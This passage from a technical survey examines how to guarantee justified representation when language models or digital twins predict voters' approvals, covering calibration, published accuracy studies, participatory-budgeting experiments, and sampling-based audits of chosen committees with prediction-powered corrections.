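| JR on average | yes | the average share who approve each outsider and no member |

A committee that satisfies JR on average always exists because a voter with several possible ballots can count as several fractions of a voter, each with a definite ballot. PAV and the greedy coverage rule then work as usual. In the candidate-probability model, the greedy rule only needs to multiply probabilities, so it runs in polynomial time.

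If voters are independent and the population is large, a committee that satisfies JR on average is also likely to satisfy JR. With k seats, the greedy rule ensures that, for each candidate left off the committee, the expected share of voters who approve that candidate but no committee member is at most 1/(k+1). JR fails only if the actual share reaches 1/k for one of these candidates. The organiser chooses the committee from the probabilities alone, so the union bound has to cover only the candidates left off, not every possible committee. With 100 candidates, the committee satisfies JR with at least 95% probability if there are about 3,400 voters for five seats, or 45,300 for ten. Finding the committee most likely to satisfy JR is hard in general, but the organiser doesn't need to find it when there are this many independent voters.

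When uncertainty about approvals is shared across voters, a committee can satisfy JR on average and still have a sizeable chance of violating it. Suppose there are ten seats, so a quota is 10% of voters, and 30% of voters approve no committee member. With probability 0.3 they all approve an unelected candidate c, and otherwise none of them do. On average, 9% of all voters are unrepresented and approve c, which is below the quota, so JR holds on average. Yet there is a 30% chance that a group of three quotas is left without a representative. If the probability is 0.4 instead, JR fails on average but still holds 60% of the time.

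### What calibration has to cover

A model is calibrated if voters approve in 40% of the cases where it gives a probability of 0.4, and likewise for other probabilities. Aziz, Kagita and colleagues assume calibration when they treat an algorithm's 70% confidence as a 0.7 chance of approval. In another of their examples, a voter stands for a group in which 60% approve a candidate. The 0.6 is then a known share, so JR "on average" is JR for the people in the groups.

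Calibration across all predictions combined doesn't guarantee JR on average. Suppose the model gives every voter a 9% chance of approving c and a 9% chance of approving d, while in fact 18% approve c and nobody approves d. The model is calibrated over the two candidates combined. But with ten seats, a quota is 10% of voters, so the model predicts less than one quota of support for c when the actual support is nearly two.

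Calibration for each candidate separately isn't enough either. In the original example of 300 voters, two thirds approve A, B and C, and the other third approve D and E. A model that uses only these totals could give every voter a probability of 2/3 for each of A, B and C and 1/3 for each of D and E, and it would be perfectly calibrated for every candidate. If we treat the approvals as independent, the expected share of voters who approve D and none of A, B and C is (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%, so {A, B, C} satisfies JR on average under the model. The true share is 33%, so the committee leaves a full quota of voters unrepresented.

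JR on average therefore requires the model to be calibrated on the probability that a voter approves a given outsider and no committee member. These probabilities only have to be right on average over the population, so errors about individual voters may cancel out. Any error left in the average uses up part of the quota gap, just as wrong ballots do in the worst-case error budget.

A 95% probability of JR is reliable only if the model is also right about how voters' approvals vary together. If the model gives each member of a group a 0.4 probability of approving each of many candidates, and 40% of those approvals occur, its predictions are calibrated whether the members decide independently or always agree. However, the risk that JR fails is very different in the two cases. Checking the 95% figure directly would require many consultations in which the model gave the same figure, since each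 consultation shows only whether JR held that time.

JR under every completion doesn't use probabilities, so it requires no calibration. But it does require every recorded answer to be correct, and Lindeboom and colleagues point out that voters can become inaccurate when they have to answer many questions. If every answer has even a tiny chance of being wrong, no approval has probability exactly 0 or 1. Aziz, Kagita and colleagues prove that in that case a committee is certain to satisfy JR only if it contains all the candidates.

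## How accurately models predict the preferences of absent people

Researchers built systems that voted on people's behalf before language models could do so. Fish and colleagues call this approach virtual democracy and give three examples. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) applied it to autonomous vehicles, Lee and colleagues (2019) to food rescue, which redistributes surplus food, and Freedman and colleagues (2020) to kidney exchange. Each system learned stakeholders' preferences in advance, predicted how they would judge the options when a decision came up, and combined the predictions. These systems used conventional machine learning and chose from a fixed set of options. In 2023, Small and colleagues experimented with using language models to predict votes on Polis.

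A JR guarantee depends on how accurately a model predicts each outside candidate's share of unrepresented supporters. With five seats, an error of 3.3 percentage points is too large for the guarantee to hold. Studies of language models mostly report average accuracy across everyone, but some give enough detail to estimate accuracy for a group that makes up 10 or 20% of the population.

### Agreement with statements a person has not rated

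Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions on their August 2024 survey about abortion. One hundred US residents answered open questions. They also rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") by how well each captured their view, and explained their ratings. For each participant and statement, the model received the participant's answers and the other four ratings, and predicted the fifth. This gave 500 predictions to compare with real ratings.

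The predictions were off by 0.93 levels on average. Because the process for choosing statements depends only on the order of the ratings, Fish and colleagues also checked how often the model correctly ordered pairs of predictions whose true ratings differed. It did so for 86.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When both ratings were of the same statement, it was correct for 83.3% of pairs, so it could distinguish a statement's supporters from its opponents and not only popular statements from unpopular ones. It rarely reversed two ratings that were more than one level apart.

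These results are good, but the conditions were favourable because participants wrote between 124 and 1,324 words on the subject of the statements, taking a median of 26 minutes. The average error also doesn't show how large the worst error, β, is. Fish and colleagues note that researchers still have to study bias against particular groups and viewpoints.

Boehmer and colleagues had less information about each person, because their system describes people only by the text they have already written. They tested it on 51 of the 2,031 participants in the Bowling Green consultation on Polis. Each of the 51 had cast at least five upvotes and five downvotes on other people's comments. GPT-4o scored five upvoted and five downvoted comments for each person. The upvoted comments had the higher average score for 84% of the people (confidence interval about 73 to 92%).

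Averaging over five comments hides mistakes about single comments. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, 84% accuracy when comparing averages of five corresponds to about 67% when comparing one upvoted comment with one downvoted comment. The closest figure from the abortion survey is 87.4%, for two ratings by the same participant.

Boehmer and colleagues ran this check on two sets of prompts, one for building slates and one for judging them, and both reached 84%. Both failed on the same four people, whereas about one shared failure would be expected if their errors were independent. The numbers are small, but the overlap suggests that the two sets share some misjudgments, which the experiments on whole slates could not detect.

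In those experiments, people's assigned statements received average ratings of 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6 from the judging prompts, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for the four simpler methods. One of the simpler methods gave GPT-4o only the topic and the word limit. On reviews of an obesity drug, the resulting slate scored 3.15, while a slate that GPT-4o wrote after reading all the reviews scored 2.75. A model can apparently score fairly well on such a measure by drawing on what people in general tend to think.

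### The abortion-policy pilot

Fish and colleagues' process produced a slate of five statements from the same 100 participants' answers. Three are clearly pro-choice and one is clearly pro-life. The fifth expresses discomfort with abortion but accepts it in cases of special hardship. Fish and colleagues then had another 100 US residents rate these statements together with five from a simpler slate, which GPT-4o had written in one step after reading all of the first group's answers.

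With five statements and 100 people, each statement should represent 20 people, so Fish and colleagues matched the new participants to the statements in groups of 20 to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 participants, 54 said their statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", for a total of 84 in the top two levels. Only one chose a rating below "well". For the simpler slate, 78 chose the top two levels and three chose a rating below "well".

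The second survey shows that people who had no part in producing the slate can find their own view in it. The survey doesn't test how well GPT-4o predicts these people's ratings, because the matching used their real ones. Both samples came from Prolific and were balanced by gender and voting in the 2020 presidential election, so the result is also weak evidence about people who differ from Prolific users in other ways.

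A slate can receive high ratings and still fail balanced justified representation (BJR). If 80 people rated their statement 6 and the other 20 rated theirs 5, everyone would feel at least "excellently" represented, but the slate would fail BJR if those 20 would all rate some other statement 6. Fish and colleagues could look for such objections only among statements that the participants had rated. A violation requires a group of 20, but when they used the simpler slate as the source of alternatives, the largest group with an objection had five members. In the reverse comparison, nine people could object to the simpler slate.

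The ratings limit which violations are possible. An objection at level 5 or below would need 20 people who rated their own statement below 5, and only 16 did. A violation among these 100 people would therefore require a statement that at least 20 of the 46 people who rated their own below 6 would rate 6. For the simpler slate, 22 people gave ratings below 5, so the ratings alone can't rule out an objection at level 5.

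### Digital twins and the average answer

In both tests of GPT-4o's predictions, the participants had already written about the subject. For someone who never took part, a model has to rely on other information. The most developed approach is the digital twin, in which a language model receives a long record of a real person's earlier answers and responds to new questions as that person.

Early results were encouraging. Park and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and compared the twins' answers to the US General Social Survey with the participants' own. Participants don't always repeat their answers two weeks later, so the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the participants' consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the result as 83% for twins based on interviews, 86% for twins that also had survey answers, and 74% for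 twins with only demographic information. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 has more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from it reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the participants' own consistency.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They had GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, act as each person's digital twin and answer the same questions. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a fraction of the answer scale.

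| Information about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Nearly nine tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers needed no information about the person. The correlation measures how well the twins distinguish people who answer the same question. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins put two random people in the right order about 56% of the time. GPT-4o ordered pairs correctly 83% of the time in the abortion survey, although that figure excludes pairs of people with equal ratings.

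Some of what the twins miss could be chance, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared answers that participants in Twin-2K-500 gave to the same questions about four weeks apart. They estimated that 61% of the variance in how participants differed from the average answer was stable. Most of this stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes one policy more than other people do. The language model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while the participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

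Ahn and colleagues also compared language models with a rule that predicts the average answer of the other participants for everyone. The rule was more accurate on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. However, it could not identify minorities, because it predicts the same ballot for every voter.

The twins recovered about 24% of the question-specific part on ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies, compared with less than 1% on 29 questions of other kinds. The policy questions are the closest to the statements in a public consultation. A longer record also helped. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 explained 2.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer when it knew only their demographics, and 4.4% when it had their full record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less than GPT-4.1. The newest model named in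 either paper is Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, so stronger models might do better.

The records contain more information than the language models extracted. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same records and to other participants' answers to the question. It explained 9.0% of the variance in the new studies, about twice as much as GPT-4.1, and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the language model there. The regression had some advantage, because the language models had not seen anyone's answers to the question. But an organiser who has already surveyed a random sample has such answers and can use them to predict everyone else's.

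### Minorities that shrink

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than the human ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. This affects small groups most, because a group with an unusual opinion answers near one end of the scale, which a model that favours the middle rarely predicts.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate if answers follow a bell curve and the model gets the average right. Suppose people approve a candidate when their answer is above some cutoff, and either 20% or 10% of people are above it, which are the Hare quotas for five and ten seats. The next table combines these assumptions with the typical spreads that Ahn and colleagues report.

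| Dataset | Spread of predictions (people = 1) | A group of 20% appears as | A group of 10% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| New studies by Peng and colleagues | 0.63 | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.58 | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments | 0.49 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| ANES, a US election survey from 2016 | 0.99 | 19.8% | 9.8% |

In the first three datasets, a full quota of voters would look far too small to claim a seat. With five seats, the shortfall is at least 10.9 points, more than three times the quota gap. The election survey is an exception because its predicted answers were almost as varied as the real ones.

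The average twin answer is often wrong as well. In the study by Peng and colleagues, it was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the average human answer. They note that a survey of ten people would be about equally accurate. Adding more twins would not reduce this error.

Training a model on people's answers can restore variety to its predictions. When Peng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the participants' earlier answers, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the spread in human answers. But Ahn and colleagues found that the trained model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people. It predicted a more realistic number of answers at the ends of the scale, but was worse at identifying who gave them.

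Assigning opinions to the wrong people matters when an organiser combines predictions with real answers, even though swapping whole ballots between people does not affect JR. In the original example of 300 voters, suppose everyone has voted on A, B and C, and a model fills in the votes on D. It predicts the correct total of 100 supporters but picks them at random. About 67 of them will be people who approve A, B and C, so {A, B, C} appears to leave only about 33 of D's supporters unrepresented, when it actually leaves 100, a full quota.

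### Demographic groups and groups that agree

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that predictions can match a survey's overall results without preserving individual answers or differences between subgroups. Studies that break errors down by subgroup are therefore more useful here. But they usually define subgroups by demographic traits, whereas JR protects groups of people who approve the same candidate, whatever their age or education.

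Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance. A model that favours middling answers would probably make larger errors about people with strong views, who are also the most likely to find that no moderate candidate satisfies them.

Some of the errors are systematic. The twins' answers showed more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than the answers of the people they represented, and rated online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. A developer who used such twins to choose rules for an AI system could underestimate how many people want tighter limits.

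*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared digital twins with real respondents on trust in the health care system. As in the human data, the twins' answers were broadly similar across demographic groups. But on two questions about distrust, the twins expressed less distrust than the respondents, by about 1.4 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would leave only about 1% of the twins as distrustful as the most distrustful 20% of people, even if the twins' answers were as varied as the real ones. An organiser who compared only age groups, genders and levels of education could therefore overlook the loss of a whole quota of distrustful people.

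### Stand-ins for voters in a city budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city should fund. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses language models to predict how many votes each project will get in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. Even accurate vote totals can't establish justified representation on their own.

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, instead predicted individual ballots and examined how those predictions affected the winners. They used data from a 2023 participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland, where voters had also answered surveys about themselves and the kinds of projects they preferred. They gave each voter's survey answers to six language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, and had each model fill in a ballot for that voter. To compare two ballots or two outcomes, they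 counted how often both ranked a pair of options in the same order.

The predicted ballots agreed with the real ones only 5.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 28% in a simpler, hypothetical vote held as part of a survey, and 84.5% for the two-way choice in US presidential elections. A conventional neural network trained on the voters' traits did slightly better than the language models. One of the weaker models, Llama3-8B, repeatedly chose from a limited set of projects, so its ballots were less diverse.

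The outcomes agreed much more closely than the ballots. Agreement averaged 69.9% under two proportional rules, the method of equal shares and Phragmén's rule. This was 31.6% higher than under the usual rule of funding the most popular projects until the money runs out. Proportional rules usually fund more projects, which makes agreement easier, but their agreement was still 22.8% higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

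Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair voting rules are resilient to errors in predicted ballots. Their explanation suggests, more narrowly, that a rule can produce similar winners from poor predictions. Equal shares funds many cheap projects that need little support, so its winners change little when the ballots do. Even with 80% of the voters missing, 84% of the winners stayed the same.

The study also tested predicted ballots for people who might not vote. Majumdar and colleagues used the surveys to identify voters with low political engagement, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions, then removed their ballots and replaced some of them with predictions. For low engagement, they replaced 94 of the 126 removed ballots in an electorate of 252. Under equal shares, this recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the full result than replacing the ballots of randomly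 chosen voters. Most of the gain came from projects that lost their funding when the ballots were removed and regained it when the predictions were added.

This is the most favourable evidence that predictions can help represent people who don't vote, but everyone in the experiment had voted and filled in surveys. The survey answers about preferred kinds of projects were the most useful part of the prompts, and agreement fell by 18.1% without them. Real non-voters seldom leave such information. If a city knows only their age and address, the twins it can build are closer to the ones built from demographics.

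The researchers measured which projects won but did not measure which voters approved none of the winning projects. The Aarau data would allow a more direct test of representation. For each project left unfunded under the predicted ballots, one could count the supporters who approve none of the funded projects, first using the predicted ballots and then using the real ones. The difference between the two counts is the error that must not exceed the quota gap.

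## Checking a chosen committee with fresh voters

Comparing the Aarau counts would take a real ballot from every voter, but a random sample is enough to test a single committee, however the organiser chose it. The organiser draws voters who had no part in the choice and asks them about the committee and the candidates left off it.

### One committee against a hundred challengers

JR requires every outside candidate's unrepresented supporters to make up less than 1/k of the population. Once the committee is fixed, this share is as easy to estimate as a single candidate's support, because each new voter either belongs to the group or doesn't. There are at most m such groups, and the only dangerous error is one that makes a group look too small. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore give

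n = ln(m/δ) / (2 · margin²)

where the margin is how far below the quota the organiser sets the pass mark.

With five seats the quota is 20%. Suppose the pass mark is 15%, so the committee passes if no group of unrepresented supporters exceeds 15% of the new voters. For 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, ln(m/δ) is ln 2,000 ≈ 7.60, and

n = 7.60 / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 1,520

With this many voters, there is at least a 95% chance that the sample understates none of the hundred shares by five points or more. If the largest share in the sample is 15%, the organiser can conclude with 95% confidence that all hundred shares are below 20% in the population.

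Choosing the committee with the greedy coverage rule took 11,900 voters. The test needs fewer, partly because it has to avoid a misleading estimate for only one committee rather than for every committee the rule might pick. The wider margin between the quota and the pass mark also helps. If the pass mark were just one quota gap below the quota, at 16.7%, the test would need 3,420 voters. The number of candidates matters much less. With 10,000 candidates and the original pass mark, 2,440 voters are enough.

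If we only want to know whether a committee satisfies JR, we can sample 600 voters instead of 1,520 and still keep the risk of passing a committee that fails below 5%. When a committee fails JR, at least one candidate has unrepresented supporters who make up 20% or more of the population. The committee can pass the check only if the sample understates that share by five points, so we don't need the union bound. The larger sample gives an upper limit for all hundred groups at once.

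A good committee can also fail the test by chance. If its largest group is 15% of the population, that group's share of the sample will often be slightly higher. To keep the risk of either mistake below 5%, the organiser can raise the pass mark to 18% and survey about 4,220 voters.

The organiser can save a lot of effort by asking each voter about the committee members first. Someone who approves a member can't be an unrepresented supporter of any candidate, so that voter needs no further questions. If the committee covers 80% of the population, only about 300 of the 1,520 voters have to be asked about the other 95 candidates.

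An organiser can sometimes verify justified representation (JR) without asking voters about outside candidates. If less than 20% of the population approves no member of a five-member committee, no outside candidate can have a full quota of unrepresented supporters. So if 600 new voters each say which of the five members they approve, and at most 15% approve none, the organiser can be 95% confident that JR holds. This test doesn't depend on the number of candidates, m, so it also works for a slate of statements chosen from all possible texts.

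### Testing the stronger axioms

Halpern and colleagues' stopping test works for EJR in the same way. It requires every outside candidate's marginal gain to be below 1/k. Each voter contributes between 0 and 1 to that gain, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies. With five seats, the same 1,520 voters are enough if the largest marginal gain in the sample is at most 0.15.

For example, suppose 10% of the new voters approve a candidate and no member, 6% approve the candidate and one member, and another 6% approve the candidate and two members. The marginal gain is then 0.10 + 0.06/2 + 0.06/3 = 0.15. For real committees, the largest marginal gain may often be well below 1/k. Local search with access to every vote often achieved this in the Polis experiments, although matrix factorisation had filled in many of those votes.

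A committee can fail this test and still satisfy EJR+, so an organiser may prefer to check EJR+ directly, with a separate count for each group size ℓ. With five seats, this requires 500 comparisons instead of 100 and raises the sample from 1,520 to about 1,840 if every share must be at least five points below its limit. The three-seat example, where a candidate has a marginal gain of 0.40, fails the first test. But its two groups, at 25% and 55% of the population, are more than eight points below one and two quotas respectively, so a sample could show that the candidate's supporters have no claim under EJR+.

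### When the result is too close to call

Kehne shows that no fixed number of voters is enough to decide whether an arbitrary committee satisfies JR.

To see why, take two populations in which one candidate's unrepresented supporters make up exactly 20% and 19.99% of voters, respectively. If the committee has five seats and no other candidate has a larger group of unrepresented supporters, it fails JR in the first population and satisfies it in the second. A sample of 1,520 voters contains on average 304 of these supporters in the first population and 303.85 in the second. Whatever test the organiser uses, its probability of passing the committee differs between the two populations by at most 1,520 × 0.0001, or about 15 percentage points. A test that wrongly passes the committee 5% of the time in the first population therefore correctly passes it at most about 20% of the time in the second.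 A much larger sample could separate these two populations, but for any sample size there are closer pairs that it can't separate.

Relaxing JR doesn't solve the problem. With α = 0.8, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%, but a committee can be just as close to 25% as to 20%.

A rule for choosing a committee can avoid this difficulty by aiming for the stricter Droop threshold, but an auditor has to assess the committee as it is. Kehne notes that if the organiser somehow knows the committee either meets the Droop threshold or fails JR, sampling on the order of log(m/δ)/ε² voters is enough to tell which, where ε is the quota gap.

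In practice, an audit needs a third verdict besides pass and fail. With 1,520 voters, the organiser can pass a committee whose largest group is at most 15% of the sample, fail one whose largest group is at least 25%, and call anything in between undecided. If the largest group is 18%, for example, the result is undecided, but the organiser can still be 95% confident that the committee represents every group of at least 23% that agrees on a candidate, which is relaxed JR with α of about 0.87. The organiser can also ask more people and test again, but the plan must divide δ between the two tests, for instance 2.5% for each.

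### Why the voters have to be new

The test needs voters whose ballots were not used to choose the committee. A rule that chooses a committee from a sample favors committees that do well on that sample, including those that do well only by chance. Under the greedy coverage rule, the unrepresented supporters of any one candidate never make up more than 1/(k+1) of the sample, whatever the population is like, so a good result on that sample is no evidence about other voters.

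An example adapted from Kehne shows how large the difference can be. The population consists of 100 equally common types of voter, and for every set of ten types there is a candidate whom exactly those types approve. There are ten seats, so ten types make up a quota. Suppose the sampled voters belong to 50 of the types. A rule can choose ten candidates who are each approved by five of these types, with no overlap, so that every sampled voter approves a member. The rule has no ballots from the other 50 types, so whether they approve any of the winners is a matter of luck. On average, about 17 types approve no member, which means that about 17% of new voters would approve nobody on the committee. Any ten of those types have a candidate in common, so the committee fails JR.

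To reuse the old ballots, the organiser would need a union bound covering every committee the rule might have chosen, which requires the same sample sizes as choosing a committee. Testing a few finalists on new ballots takes far fewer voters. If the organiser fixes ten committees before looking at the new ballots, there are 1,000 shares to estimate instead of 100, and 1,980 voters are enough to test all ten at the 15% pass mark. The organiser may then pick whichever finalist did best.

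Voters no longer count as fresh once their answers have influenced the committee. If a committee fails the check and the organiser replaces its weakest member with the candidate who had the most unrepresented supporters, the revised committee must be checked with another sample. Every sample also has to be random, because any bias in the pool reduces the margin.

### Correcting predictions with real answers

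Predictions can replace some of the real answers in an audit, even if the organiser doesn't trust the model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method. Survey statisticians know its simplest form as the difference estimator, which works as follows for one outside candidate.

1. Use predicted ballots for the whole population to calculate the share who approve the candidate and no committee member.
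2. Obtain real ballots from a random sample, and compare each with the model's prediction for the same person.
3. Add the average error to the predicted share.

As a formula, this is

corrected share = average prediction over everyone + average of (real − predicted) over the sample

where "real" and "predicted" are 1 for an unrepresented supporter and 0 for anyone else.

Suppose the predicted share is 12%, and the organiser collects 500 real ballots. The model missed 17 unrepresented supporters among these voters and wrongly counted three other people, so it was wrong about 4% of the sample. Overall, it undercounted by (17 − 3)/500, or 2.8 percentage points, so the corrected share is 14.8%. This estimate is right on average however poor the model is, because the organiser measures the model's errors on real ballots.

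Good predictions reduce the number of real answers because they leave less to estimate. If the true share is 15%, the answers of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. With predictions, the sample only has to estimate the average error. If the model is wrong about 4% of voters, the error is 0 for 96% of them and either 1 or −1 for the rest. The average squared error is then 0.04, and the variance can't be higher than that. The variance of a sample average is the variance of one observation divided by n, so the same precision takes

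0.04 / 0.1275 ≈ 0.31

times as many real answers, or about 314 instead of 1,000. This assumes predictions for the whole population, or for a sample so large that its own error is negligible.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the numbers, so it doesn't show this reduction. The errors range from −1 to 1, twice the range of the answers, so the inequality would require 6,080 real ballots with predictions, compared with 1,520 without them. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. For the same test, it gives about 990 real ballots without predictions and 350 with them, if the organiser can be sure that at most 4% of the predicted ballots contain a mistake. The usual prediction-powered intervals estimate the variance from the sample instead, and many of them rely on large-sample approximations. Among 350 voters, a 4% error rate means only about 14 errors, which is little data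 for estimating the variance when the result has to hold for a hundred candidates at once.

After the correction, prediction errors only add noise, which shrinks as more people answer. In the earlier error budget, wrongly predicted ballots for 4% of voters exceeded the whole quota gap for five seats, and adding voters could not reduce that error.

A bad model can add more noise than it removes. If the true share is 15% and the model's misses and false alarms are equally common, this happens once the model is wrong about more than roughly 13% of voters. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by estimating from the data how much weight to give the predictions, with the weight falling towards zero when they are uninformative. In large samples, the resulting estimate is essentially never worse than one based on the real answers alone.

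If predictions are available for everyone and given the best weight, the number of real answers needed falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between predictions and answers. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.20 with people's own answers, which would reduce the number needed by only 4%. Reducing it by two thirds would require a correlation of about 0.82.

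The basic method requires a model that was not trained on the real answers used to correct it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) removes the need to set some answers aside for training by dividing the answers into parts and using each part to correct a model trained on the others. An organiser can choose a committee using predicted ballots for the whole population and reuse those predictions in the audit, as long as the real answers come from new voters.

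The method in these three papers applies directly here because the shares in the JR and EJR+ tests, like the marginal gain, are averages over voters. None of the papers proves a theorem about proportional representation.

### Audits of real selections

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audited JR in 12 sessions from three deliberative polls, in which samples of citizens discussed American electoral reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. Participants in each session proposed 48 to 293 questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator selected seven to eleven of them.

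Nobody had rated the questions, so De and colleagues inferred the ratings. They used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and assumed that participants value a question more the closer it is to their own. Groups can object as in BJR, but only in favour of a question that someone proposed, and each participant judges the slate by the closest question on it instead of one assigned to them. The audit finds the largest group that can object and divides its size by the quota, so a result below 1 means the slate satisfies JR.

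The moderators' slates failed JR in six of the 12 sessions. In the worst case, the largest group with an objection was 2.2 quotas, or about 60 of 293 participants. GPT-4o wrote 100 slates for each session. On average, the largest group objecting to these slates was smaller than for the moderator's slate in ten sessions, but it was still above one quota in three sessions. For the best of the 100 slates, it was below 0.6 quotas in every session. For slates that an optimisation program selected from the participants' own questions, it was between 0.24 and 0.53 quotas.

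The comparison favours the last two methods because De and colleagues used the same inferred utilities to select those slates and to judge them. Any errors in the utilities that raised a slate's score also made it more likely to be selected. As a partial check, they judged the program's slates with other language models' measures of similarity, and the results stayed low. They also tested the measures on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. A duplicate pair scored higher than a non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time. But they didn't ask the participants whether the selected questions represented them, and they recommend doing so in future deliberations.

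These audits also cover only the session participants. The smaller sessions had about 57 proposed questions and eight places. Even if 57 people were a random sample of the country, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would allow the sample to understate a group's share by 25 percentage points, twice the quota.

Mahajan (2026) audits AI summaries of submissions to Canada's national consultation on AI. The method uses ideas from optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, to track how summarisation transforms, filters or loses individual submissions. It does not test JR, and a summary can be close to the submissions on average while reflecting none of the views of a full quota of people.

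For stronger axioms, computation can be a bigger obstacle than the number of voters. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2022), in *Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting*, assume the auditor knows everyone's preferences and ask how close a given committee is to the core. They measure this by how far each voter's share of the budget would have to shrink before no group could afford a committee that all its members prefer. Approximating this number within a factor of less than about 1.37 is NP-hard, even with approval ballots. Their polynomial-time method can be off by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates or voters, whichever is smaller.

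A test of JR considers only one challenger at a time, but a test of the core has to consider every alternative committee of up to k candidates. With five seats and 100 candidates, there are about 79 million. By the union bound, about 4,240 new voters with full ballots are still enough if, for every alternative, the share who prefer it is at least five percentage points below the share needed to claim it. A computer can check 79 million alternatives, but with ten seats there are 19 trillion, so a practical audit needs a shortcut.

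For approval ballots, Munagala and colleagues define Lindahl priceability, a condition stricter than being in the core. Under it, each voter faces personal prices for the candidates, and all voters, given equal budgets, would buy the same committee. An auditor can check this in polynomial time. A committee that passes is in the core, but one that fails may still be in the core.
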